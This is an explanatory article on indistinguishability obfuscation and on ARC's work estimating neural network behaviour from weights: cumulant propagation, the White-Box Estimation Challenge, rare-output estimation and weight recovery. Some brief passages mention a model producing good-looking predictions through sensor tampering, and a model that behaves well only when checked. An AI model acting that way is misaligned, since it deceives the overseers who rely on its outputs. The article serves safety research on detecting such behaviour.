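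The reason for an output can also matter when a single program produces the same output in different ways for different inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, is concerned about models that predict what cameras and other sensors will show. Such a model might predict smiling faces because people will be happy or because someone will tamper with the cameras. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* compares this with Fermat's test for prime numbers, which tests a number *n* by picking a random smaller number *a* and checking whether *aⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. Every prime passes, but so does 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor of 561, all happen to divide 560. Someone who uses the test to search for a prime with some rare property may find a number like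 561 instead.

ARC hoped to prove that an efficient method can always tell sufficiently different mechanisms apart, but gave only about a 20 percent chance that a version strong enough to rule out sensor tampering is true. It knew of no clear counterexample. Primes and numbers like 561 aren't a counterexample, because better tests such as Rabin–Miller tell them apart. But mathematicians found those tests only in the 1970s, and ARC saw no obvious way to derive them automatically from the code of Fermat's test.

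## Whether such obfuscators can be built

In 2001, Barak and colleagues defined indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which hides which of two equivalent programs of the same size was obfuscated, but they did not know how to achieve it efficiently. In 2013, Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry, Shai Halevi, Mariana Raykova, Amit Sahai and Brent Waters proposed the first candidate construction for general circuits.

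### The 2013 candidate

Their obfuscator rewrites a shallow circuit as a long sequence of pairs of matrices. Each pair has one matrix for an input bit of 0 and one for a 1, and multiplying the matrices that match the input gives the output. (Fully homomorphic encryption then extends the method to deeper circuits.) The obfuscator scrambles neighboring matrices with random factors that cancel in the product, and hides every entry with a multilinear map. This encoding lets anyone add hidden numbers, multiply them a limited number of times, and test whether the result is zero, and it was meant to reveal nothing else.

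The zero test is the weak point. In the known multilinear maps, each hidden number carries random noise, and a successful test leaves behind a number that depends on this noise and on other secrets. An attacker who runs the program on many inputs can collect these numbers and solve for the secrets. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) cites a dozen papers from 2014 to 2019 in connection with attacks on the assumptions behind such candidates. Some versions remain unbroken, but according to *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption* (Hsieh, Jain and Lin, 2025), nobody has tied their security to a simply stated hard problem.

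### A small saving is enough

Many later constructions start from an easier task called exponentially efficient iO, or xiO. It covers only circuits whose complete input-output table is short enough to write out, such as a circuit with 20 input bits and 2²⁰ rows, about a million. The obfuscator may run long enough to compute this table. Publishing the table would already hide the circuit's form perfectly, so xiO also requires the result to be noticeably shorter than the table, say 2¹⁸ bits instead of 2²⁰. An xiO obfuscator can be used to obfuscate all circuits if learning with errors (LWE) is hard enough.

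The step to all circuits uses functional encryption. Each key in such a scheme belongs to a function F, and applying it to an encryption of x reveals F(x) and nothing else about x. *Obfuscation* (2026), the first of three essays by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, attributes the route from functional encryption to iO to two papers from 2015.

To obfuscate a circuit C with 40 input bits, the obfuscator encrypts C together with an empty string. A first key turns this into two new encryptions, one of C with the string 0 and one of C with the string 1. Each of the next 39 keys extends the strings by another bit in the same way, and a final key runs C on the finished 40-bit string and outputs the answer. The published program consists of the first encryption and the 41 keys. To run it on a particular input, a user keeps only the encryption that matches the input's next bit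 at each step, and so never has to compute the other trillion or so finished strings. C stays encrypted throughout.

This works only if encrypting takes less computation than the key will later perform. Each encryption has to unfold into two encryptions for the next level. If the work of encrypting grew in proportion to the work of unfolding, it would at least double with every level, reaching a factor of 2⁴⁰ at the top. A modest saving of the xiO kind prevents this doubling.

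The security proof compares two equivalent circuits one input at a time, so for n-bit inputs it has about 2ⁿ steps, and an attacker might gain a small advantage at each. The ingredients must therefore resist attacks that run for longer than 2ⁿ time. Jain and colleagues assume subexponential security, meaning no attack succeeds in time 2^(λᶜ) for some fixed c above zero, where λ is a security parameter that the designer can raise. If c is 1/2, 128-bit inputs require a λ above 128², or 16,384.

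### The four assumptions of 2020

Jain and colleagues built iO from four assumptions that cryptographers had introduced for other purposes:

- SXDH: in each of two algebraic groups, nobody can efficiently recognize the product of two numbers hidden as exponents, even with a bilinear map, which multiplies a number hidden in one group by a number hidden in the other.
- LWE: linear equations in secret numbers look random if every answer is off by a small amount.
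- Learning parity with noise (LPN) over large fields: such equations also look random if most answers are exactly right and a few are replaced by random numbers.
- Local pseudorandom generators: some functions stretch a random string, called the seed, into a considerably longer random-looking one, although each output bit depends on only a few seed bits.

Although most of the answers in LPN are correct, solving the equations in the ordinary way almost always fails when there are many unknowns. With 10,000 unknowns and an error rate of one in 100, an attacker could pick 10,000 equations and solve them, but the solution would be right only if all 10,000 answers were correct. The chance of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

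A bilinear map allows only one multiplication of hidden numbers, whereas the 2013 candidate needed many. Using a bilinear map avoids the broken tool but restricts the encryption to quadratic expressions. Earlier work had shown that quadratic expressions are enough if there is a pseudorandom generator whose output is quadratic in the secret part of its seed. Ordinary local generators need more multiplications.

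Jain and colleagues hide the seed σ of an ordinary generator by publishing a random matrix A and

b = sA + e + σ,

where s is a much shorter secret and e is zero in most places. Subtracting sA from b gives σ + e, which is the right seed except in about one place in 100. If each output bit depends on five places, about 95 percent of the output bits come out right. The calculation now involves s, which is short enough that the author can multiply its entries together in advance and include the products in the secret seed. The remaining work is quadratic. The author also includes a compressed set of corrections for the bits that would come out wrong.

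Their later paper needs only three assumptions. It drops LWE and replaces SXDH with the decisional linear assumption, which is that nobody can recognize the sum of two hidden exponents in a group with a bilinear map. Hsieh and colleagues add that a sparse form of LPN can replace the local generator.

### Lattices and quantum computers

A large quantum computer running Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm could recover the hidden exponents. This would break SXDH and the decisional linear assumption, so the security proofs of both constructions would no longer hold. Nobody knows of a comparable quantum attack on LWE, LPN or local generators. Cryptographers would like to build iO from LWE alone. The difficulty of LWE is linked to problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

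The lattice proposals encrypt a circuit so that anyone can compute an encrypted table of all its outputs, and they provide a short hint that decrypts the table. The hint must reveal the outputs without weakening the rest of the encryption, and each proposal relies on a new assumption that it does. By 2025, cryptanalysts had found attacks or counterexamples for all the earlier assumptions of this type that Hsieh and colleagues examined. A counterexample shows that a specially chosen version of an assumption fails, which doesn't always break the intended scheme.

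Hsieh and colleagues proposed a different hint, the random choices behind an encryption of zero. Anyone can use these choices to encrypt zero again and get exactly the same ciphertext. Some earlier hints satisfied their equations only approximately, and the small differences leaked the noise that protects LWE. The new assumption withstood the attacks that Hsieh and colleagues tried, but researchers have had little time to find others. At the same conference, Cini, Lai and Woo (2025) presented another lattice-based candidate in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*.

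Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, instead narrowed the problem by proving that, given subexponentially secure LWE, an obfuscator that achieves a suitable form of iO for pseudorandom functions is enough to obfuscate all circuits. Nobody has built such an obfuscator from LWE alone. The cryptographer Yuval Ishai told lakshmic5 (2026), in *A Decade in Cryptography Research*, that researchers were fairly confident that iO can withstand quantum computers, but "we still haven't nailed down this result from nice assumptions".

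### Scrambling a circuit piece by piece

Local mixing, which does not rely on these algebraic problems, shuffles a circuit by replacing small groups of gates with equivalent ones. Chamon and colleagues, whose work helped inspire the approach, compare this to removing the barriers between containers of gas and letting the gases mix.

*Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026) explains why the method first makes the circuit reversible. An AND gate gives the same output for 00, 01 and 10, so long random chains of such gates destroy information and have few possible outputs. A reversible gate loses no information, and arbitrarily long sequences of other reversible gates can replace it. In Buterin's example, an adder for two-bit numbers grows from eight ordinary gates to 16 reversible ones on 14 wires. Some wires must start at fixed values, so another step before the mixing prevents users from learning about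 the circuit by changing those values or running it backwards.

No proof shows that undoing the obfuscation would require solving a recognized hard problem. Confidence would have to come from years of failed attacks, as it did for everyday hash functions, and Buterin notes that earlier attempts to hide keys inside code this way left a "graveyard" of failures. The designers hope AI can fit decades of attack and repair into a few years. If Chamon and colleagues are right, there are also pairs of equivalent circuits that local replacements can't feasibly turn into each other.

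### AI-found results that touch the assumptions

In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. This means that some satisfiability problems researchers thought needed exponential time have faster algorithms, but not that P equals NP (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). The result matters for local generators because finding the seed is a satisfiability problem in which each output bit is a condition on a few seed bits. It also weakens an argument for the Black-Box Hypothesis, because contradicting the Exponential Time Hypothesis no longer counts against a proposed counterexample.

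Researchers in Bochum then used the result to attack elliptic curves, the usual source of bilinear maps. kjfriedo reports in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* that their algorithm recovers a hidden exponent on a b-bit curve in time 2^O(b/(log b)^¼), where the best general methods had taken exponential time. The improvement grows very slowly with b. Ignoring constants, the divisor (log b)^¼ rises from about 1.7 to 2 as b goes from 256 to 65,536.

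Neither result refutes the assumptions behind iO. Those assumptions require attacks to take at least 2^(λᶜ) steps for some c, which may be small. An attack that only divides the exponent by a slowly growing factor still takes more steps than this for every c below 1. For curves with a bilinear map, faster attacks were already known, because the map lets an attacker move the problem into a finite field, where subexponential algorithms have existed for decades.

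Anthropic's Claude also found a quantum attack on encryption standards based on structured lattices. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations and does not improve attacks on the less structured lattices that plain LWE relies on.

The unpublished results are harder to assess. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) identifies it as elliptic-curve cryptography. The US National Security Agency still accepts curves of 384 and 521 bits for now, which suggests that the attacks require more computation as curves grow. If so, larger curves would restore the protection. A polynomial-time attack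 that also worked on curves with bilinear maps would remove the basis for the security of the 2020 construction and its successor, even without a quantum computer.

A construction can also fail even when its assumption holds. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to break eight published cryptographic constructions. In every case, the designers had made an error in how they used the underlying problem. Designers could make such an error in many places in an obfuscator that stacks many constructions.

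### Running times and sizes

Buterin estimates that the constructions with the best security proofs need more than λ¹⁰ steps. For λ = 100, that is more than 10²⁰ steps, which would take over 3,000 years at a billion steps per second. *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) puts the running time beyond the lifetime of the universe.

The same essay describes Diamond iO, a lattice-based design that removes one of the most computationally demanding layers. It needs far less computation but is still infeasible to run, and it relies on less tested assumptions. One of these belongs to the private-coin evasive LWE family, for which Hsieh and colleagues found counterexamples. Privacy and Scaling Explorations' *Machina iO*, a roadmap for making this line of work practical, lists "≥64-bit obfuscation" among its 2026 goals and gives its progress as 20 percent.

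Programmers ran early obfuscators, which were based on multilinear maps, on tiny programs. At a 2014 conference, one team released a 25-gigabyte obfuscated password check as a public challenge. Daniel Bernstein, Andreas Hülsing, Tanja Lange and Ruben Niederhagen found the password in 19 minutes with 21 PCs.

### What it means to say that iO exists

When cryptographers say that iO exists, they mean that a polynomial-time method exists whose security follows from plausible conjectures. The conjectures could be false, but that wouldn't rule out iO. For example, if P equalled NP, all four assumptions of 2020 would fail, but iO would still exist because an obfuscator could find a canonical circuit quickly.

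An obfuscator's exact running time doesn't matter to an argument about what is possible in principle, as long as it is polynomial. Even an obfuscator with a running time of λ¹⁰ or λ¹⁰⁰ refutes the claim that an efficient method could always tell from a network's weights which of two equivalent designs its author used. That claim covers every network that someone could efficiently produce, and "efficient" here means in polynomial time, however large the exponent.

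An argument from obfuscation applies to present models only if they have been obfuscated, and the computation required rules that out for large networks. A network with 100 billion weights of 8 bits each, computing with 32-bit numbers, corresponds to roughly 2.6 × 10¹³ gates. Even if a future obfuscator added only a million operations per gate, a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about seven hours for a single pass through the network, and a language model makes one such pass for each word or part of a word that it writes. Ordinary training doesn't include an obfuscation step. The weights of existing models may be hard to read for other reasons, but the security proofs for iO don't apply to weights that haven't been obfuscated.

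## Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights instead of from samples

Anyone who has the weights of an unobfuscated network can follow every step of its computation. ARC, the AI safety nonprofit, wants to use this access to predict what a network does on average over many inputs, such as how often it produces a harmful output. People usually estimate such averages by sampling, or running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. ARC believes that an algorithm with enough information about a network's structure can do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation.

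Sampling already measures common outputs well, so estimating them from the weights adds little, but an event with probability p takes about 1/p runs to appear once.

### Three independent conditions

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the possible reduction in runs with a program that examines a network's output and reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. On random inputs, each condition holds one time in a million. If an analyst can tell from the structure of the network and the program that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the three probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating each probability separately takes about a million runs, or three million in all. Counting catastrophes directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, or more than 30,000 years at a million runs a second.

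Three million runs give only a rough estimate, because each condition will occur about once in its million runs. Estimating each probability to within about 10 percent would take roughly 300 million runs in total, which is still feasible.

The saving depends on the conditions being independent. If they actually occurred together on one input in a billion, catastrophes would be a billion times more common than the analyst estimated, and three million runs would almost certainly not reveal this. The evidence for independence therefore has to come from the network's structure.

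### The matching sampling principle

ARC's general claim is the matching sampling principle, which uses sampling as the standard to meet. Averaging the outputs of 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. With ε = 0.01, this takes 10,000 runs. If the output is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the variance is 1/4 and the typical error is half a percentage point.

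In ARC's first version of the principle, every network architecture has an estimator G. This algorithm receives the weights θ, the tolerance ε and an explanation π, which is a string describing the network's structure. For every choice of weights there must be an explanation that makes the estimator meet these conditions at every ε:

- **Length:** π is at most a constant factor longer than θ.
- **Time:** G takes no longer than about 1/ε² forward passes, where a forward pass is one run of the network on one input.
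- **Accuracy:** the squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output.
- **Method:** G is "mechanistic", which roughly means that it deduces its answer from the structure and does not extrapolate from examples.

ARC expects explanations to be as large as the networks they describe and possibly as unreadable to people, since only the estimator has to use them.

This version has a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the correct average. ARC closes it by splitting the network's input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator now has to predict the average over x for a randomly chosen c, and the accuracy condition becomes

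E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]],

where M_θ is the network with weights θ. If the context is 100 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰ different averages, far too many to list in an explanation about as long as the weights. The condition covers the average over contexts and not every single one, because a context could itself be the text of a program that the network runs on x. An explanation written before anyone chose the context can't describe every possible program.

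ARC argues for the principle on the grounds that a large discrepancy must have a cause. Suppose a simple calculation predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49 percent. Detecting this difference by sampling would take about 10,000 runs. One possible cause is that several gates use the same inputs and so produce correlated results, which could be described in an explanation. Another is that only ten of the inputs affect the output, and that by chance 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. The explanation then only has to list the ten inputs, and the estimator can run all 1,024 combinations to get the exact answer with about a tenth of the sampler's work.

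If there is time for only 512 runs, the estimator can check 512 combinations and count each of the others as one half. Its expected squared error is about a quarter of that from 512 random runs. Because the advantage can be this modest, ARC claims only that mechanistic estimators can match sampling in general.

Matching sampling is a weak requirement for rare events. For an event with probability 10⁻¹⁸ and a budget of a million runs, the accuracy condition permits an error of 10⁻¹², so an estimator that always returns zero would satisfy it. ARC hopes that any mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better on highly structured ones, including trained networks, but the principle doesn't guarantee this. It also doesn't provide a way to find the explanation. ARC hopes to build up the explanation during training, partly because indistinguishability obfuscation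 could hide the structure of finished weights.

### What makes an estimate mechanistic

Mean propagation is a simple mechanistic method. For a circuit, it calculates the probability that each wire carries a 1, treating the wires that enter a gate as independent. In a 40-bit password check, each of the forty wires entering the AND gates carries a 1 half the time. Multiplying these probabilities gives 2⁻⁴⁰, the exact probability that the check outputs 1, without running the circuit.

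Mean propagation fails when wires are correlated. ARC's example is (x AND y) AND (y AND z), which outputs 1 for one in eight inputs. The method counts y twice, so it estimates one in sixteen.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes the rule behind such methods as never assuming that unseen behavior resembles behavior already seen. One of its examples is a function that equals +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. The task is to estimate its average over all numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Suppose the function's values at 1,000 random numbers add up to 40. Sampling divides that sum by 1,000, which gives an estimate of 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts from zero, because there is no known reason to expect either value more often, and corrects only for the numbers tested. It therefore divides the sum by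 2³⁰, which gives about 0.00000004. If the function did favor +1, the estimator could account for that only after someone supplied a structural reason for it.

The rule also applies to the parts of a network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, a mechanistic estimator is not allowed to treat them as correlated in general on that basis.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". The term depends on the reasoning behind an estimate, which is harder to specify than the steps that produce it. A ban on random numbers would wrongly exclude the estimator in the prime-factor example, which may choose at random which numbers to test. It would also allow quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which can use a fixed set of evenly spread inputs but still assume that the other inputs behave similarly.

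ARC's researchers looked for a formal property that could stand in for a definition. The squared error of sampling after N random runs is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of these errors over all N grows without limit. They conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, so that its squared errors add up to a finite total. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report finding such estimators for several problems, including estimating the fraction of inputs that satisfy a random logical formula. An internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample, which the researchers verified in the proof checker Lean. It refutes a version of the conjecture that counts queries, which makes the version about computing time very likely false.

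According to Hilton and colleagues, the matching sampling principle is a weaker claim, so the counterexample does not refute it. Even without the counterexample, their property would have been an imperfect test of whether an algorithm is mechanistic, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods often have it too. ARC still has to judge case by case.

### How cumulant propagation works

For wide networks with random weights, ARC uses cumulant propagation, which is related to mean propagation but more accurate. This method starts from a statistical description of all the inputs and computes, layer by layer, how the weights change that description, without running the network on any particular input.

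The description consists of numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means of the neurons' activations, and second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution (a bell curve), so they measure how far the activations' distribution is from normal.

For example, suppose a small network has two independent inputs, x and y, each drawn from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and a neuron that computes h₁ = ReLU(0.6x + 0.8y).

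1. The weighted sum has mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. It is also normal, because sums of independent normal variables are normal.
2. ReLU turns the negative half of the values into zeros. This gives the activation a mean of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399.
3. The mean of the squared activation is 0.5, since only half of the values remain. The variance is therefore 0.5 − 0.399², or about 0.341.

These results are exact. A neighboring neuron, h₂ = ReLU(0.8x − 0.6y), has the same mean and variance, and it is independent of h₁ because the covariance of the two weighted sums is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

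A neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(h₁ − h₂). The difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682, so its standard deviation is 0.826. If the algorithm treats the difference as normal, it predicts a mean activation of 0.826 × 0.399, or about 0.329. The true value is 0.282. The prediction is about 17 percent too high because h₁ − h₂ is not normal; for example, it is exactly zero on a quarter of inputs.

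The error shrinks in wide networks, because a sum of hundreds of activations with random weights is usually much closer to a normal distribution than a difference of two. Tracking third- and higher-order cumulants reduces the error further but requires far more values. A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 entries in its covariance matrix and about 16.8 million third-order cumulants, and each further order multiplies the number by 256.

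Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, made two changes that let the method compete with sampling. They store the higher-order cumulants in a compressed form, which cuts the running time by a factor of about the network's width. They also calculate cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once, such as variances, more carefully than the rest. The covariance between two different neurons is typically small in a wide network, but a neuron's own variance doesn't shrink as width increases. When they removed the more careful calculation, the error stopped falling with width.

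### Results on wide random networks

Wu and colleagues tested the method on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds into every neuron in the next. They drew the weights at random, as developers do before training, and drew the inputs from a standard normal distribution. The algorithm used each network's weights to predict the mean of each output. They varied the width from 4 to 256 neurons, the number of hidden layers from 2 to 12, and the highest cumulant order from 1 to 4. To find the correct means, they ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs.

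At a width of 256, the best versions compared with sampling as follows, for equal numbers of arithmetic operations:

| Hidden layers | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better than sampling |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once the cumulant order reaches 4 |

With only one hidden layer, the method is exact. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, by comparison, was at most about 10 times better than ordinary sampling.

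Wu and colleagues also proved a general result for networks of fixed depth whose activation functions are polynomials. For a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε², while their algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². The proof applies when ε² is no larger than about 1/n². For any given depth, their algorithm is therefore faster than sampling once the network is wide enough, but the necessary width may be very large.

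The method's main weakness is that its error grows with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for a network with L hidden layers of width n, using cumulants up to order K, the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly agree. With K = 4, doubling the number of layers would make this limit 16 times larger, while the error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. In narrow networks, adding higher-order cumulants can even make the estimate worse. The comparisons also count arithmetic operations rather than running time. When compared by running time, the algorithm often does worse than sampling because ARC has not optimized it for real hardware.

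ARC has similar methods for other random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) covers the chance that a random point lies on the chosen side of many random planes, the fraction of inputs that satisfy a random formula, and the permanent of a random matrix. None of these problems has learned parameters.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

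ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd set up a contest in 2026 to find better methods, especially for deep networks. Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that they strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely, but they allowed contestants to use any method.

Each entry was a program that received the weights of a random ReLU network and predicted the mean activation of every neuron. Only the predictions for the last layer counted toward the ranking. AIcrowd limited the number of arithmetic operations so that faster hardware gave no advantage. It multiplied the mean squared error by the fraction of the limit used, counting any fraction below half as half. The lowest score won. If a program exceeded the limit on a network, AIcrowd replaced its predictions for that network with zeros.

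The networks changed from round to round:

| Round | Width | Layers | Operations allowed per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² |

In every round, the budget allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) called the extra depth "a genuinely tougher estimation problem".

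AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), one contestant's survey of the write-ups that others had published, found that the leading published entries used sets of directions spread very evenly through the input space instead of choosing inputs independently at random. In one team's tests, independent random inputs gave 2.36 times the squared error of such a set.

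These entries also used the weights. Some calculated the first layer's effects exactly, and several identified neurons that almost never activated and left them out, so each run took less compute. Inspecting the weights therefore helped, though mostly by making sampling more efficient.

The same team, Team Puffi, also submitted a purely mechanistic estimator. Across 32 layers, its squared error was 77 percent lower than that of ARC's third-order method and 48 percent lower than that of the fourth-order method, which needed roughly 200 times as much computation. But on the same networks, its error was almost eight times that of the evenly spread samples. When the team used a mechanistic calculation of the first nine layers to correct the sampled answer, the final error fell by about 18 percent.

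To find where mechanistic estimates go wrong, another contestant gave an estimator the true means and covariances at every layer. jamesrahenry reports that it would have placed about fifth. This suggests that errors building up from layer to layer cause much of the inaccuracy, more than the normal approximation at any single layer does. Two entries at the top of the public leaderboard had accuracy that no published method could explain, and a final rescoring removed them from the top.

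The Phase 1 result counts against the expectation that mechanistic methods would win, at least for the algorithms that contestants found in the time available. It doesn't contradict ARC's theorem, which concerns networks that are very wide for their depth. For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower to give cumulant propagation a better chance. Submissions closed on October 17, 2026, and winners were due to be announced on November 15. ARC set aside $20,000 for the best algorithmic idea in that round. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC expresses less interest in methods that rely heavily on sampling.

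### Rare outputs

Cumulant propagation has a larger advantage when the event is rare. Wu and colleagues tested this on random networks of width 256 by replacing the last activation function with a check of whether a neuron's weighted sum exceeded 3. They compared their third-order method with 5,695 random runs, which took a similar amount of computation. Sampling is worse than always guessing zero when the probability is below about one in 5,695. The third-order estimates had a relative error under 30 percent for probabilities 100 times lower than that, or about two in a million. They remained better than every alternative tested down to nearly two in 100 million.

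An earlier study looked at trained networks. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked how often a small language model produces a particular token (a word or part of a word) when its inputs come from a precisely specified distribution. They compared two approaches with ordinary sampling:

- **Importance sampling** searches for inputs that lead to the rare output, uses them more often than they would naturally occur, and then corrects for this. If the search makes an input a thousand times more common, each occurrence counts as only a thousandth.
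- **Activation extrapolation** runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the scores it computes for possible tokens, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output.

Both approaches were more accurate than ordinary sampling. In this comparison, importance sampling, which searches for suitable inputs and runs the model on them, was more accurate than extrapolating from the model's internal state.

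*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) examines outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and points out a weakness in one extrapolation method. The method splits each recorded activation into a part that favors the target token and a remainder, then combines parts from different inputs, so a thousand recorded activations give a million combinations. The combinations are realistic if the two parts are independent, but the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated. For example, if x is a standard normal variable, x and x² are uncorrelated even though x completely determines x². The estimate can therefore be biased when activations aren't normally distributed. As with the three conditions, a false assumption of independence can ruin an estimate of a very rare event.

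### Why trained networks are harder

Cumulant propagation relies on the approximation that low-order cumulants contain most of the important information. This usually holds in a wide random network, but training can undermine it. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that in a trained network, particular higher-order cumulants can matter much more.

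Parity is an extreme example. Suppose a network computes the product of 20 random values, each +1 or −1. Any 20 of the 21 values, including the product, are independent of one another, so the connection between them appears only in the 21st-order cumulant that involves them all. An algorithm can't track every cumulant of that order, so an explanation would have to specify the one that matters.

Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by adjusting its weights to reduce a mechanistic estimate of the error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. They suggest the estimates may have become less reliable as training made the smaller network less random.

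ARC has also worked on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. *Competing with sampling* reports substantial progress on these but no complete solution. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes a collection of very small models trained on algorithmic tasks. The largest that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters but failed. By comparison, the random networks in Phase 1 of the contest had about 2.1 million parameters.

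Another obstacle is that realistic inputs don't follow a known formula. For example, nobody can calculate from a chatbot's weights alone how often users will ask for help with homework. *A Mike's-Eye View* accepts that an estimator must learn about the inputs from samples, but not that it must learn about the model that way. Training has selected the model's weights, but not the users' questions, for producing good-looking results, so the model might behave well only when someone is checking.

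The matching sampling principle remains unproved, and it would have surprising consequences. Wu and colleagues note that, if the principle holds, one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of their strategies. For this to work on trained networks, ARC needs a way to identify the structure that training creates and pass it to the estimator. ARC acknowledged in June 2026 that it did not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind.

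## What queries recover from a neural network and what its weights add

Mechanistic estimators need a network's weights as input, but a tester may work out the weights from the network's outputs. If that takes few enough queries, publishing the weights gives the tester nothing new. The gap between black-box and white-box access therefore depends on how much of the network its outputs determine and how many queries it takes to recover that much.

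### One neuron

The function 2 · max(0, 3x − 6) is a network with one ReLU neuron. It outputs 0 up to a kink at x = 2, then rises with slope 6. A tester who knows the network has this form can find the kink and the slope with two queries. The outputs are 6 at x = 3 and 12 at x = 4, so the line through these points has slope 6 and reaches zero at x = 2.

But 3 · max(0, 2x − 4) has the same kink and the same slope, so it is the same function. In fact,

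(6/c) · max(0, cx − 2c)

gives the same outputs for every positive c. The network has three parameters (an outer weight, an inner weight and a bias), while the function fixes only two quantities. No query on any input can tell c = 3 from c = 2.

In a larger network, anyone can rescale each hidden neuron in this way and reorder the neurons within a layer. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) calls these two operations positive rescaling and permutation. A network is identifiable if these operations are the only ways to change its weights without changing its function.

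### What the complete function determines

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that the outputs of many deep ReLU networks determine both the architecture and the weights, up to these two operations. Their proof uses each neuron's boundary, the set of inputs where the neuron switches between inactive and active, because the function's slope changes there. The boundary of a first-layer neuron is a straight line if the network has two inputs, or a flat surface if it has more. The boundary of a neuron in a later layer bends where it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer.

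For example, a network with inputs x and y might have a first layer that computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(y), and a second-layer neuron that computes ReLU(ReLU(y) + 0.5 · ReLU(x) − 1). Where y is positive, the second-layer neuron's boundary is the horizontal line y = 1 for negative x and the sloping line y = 1 − 0.5x for positive x. The bend at x = 0 shows that this neuron receives input from ReLU(x), and the change in slope gives the weight of that connection relative to the weight on ReLU(y).

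The theorem has three conditions:

- The function's slope changes at every boundary. This can fail if, for example, a whole layer outputs zero on some inputs.
- The boundaries of any two connected neurons cross somewhere.
- The weights lie outside an exceptional set that has zero volume.

In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) considered ReLU networks whose layers never get wider from input to output. For each such architecture with at least two neurons in every hidden layer, they constructed a network that is identifiable among "general" networks, a class that excludes degenerate cases but contains almost all networks. The outputs on all inputs in some small region are enough to identify it. They also cite a 1994 result by Fefferman and Markel for networks that use the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU. The complete function of such a network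 determines its architecture and its weights, except for the order of the neurons and some signs.

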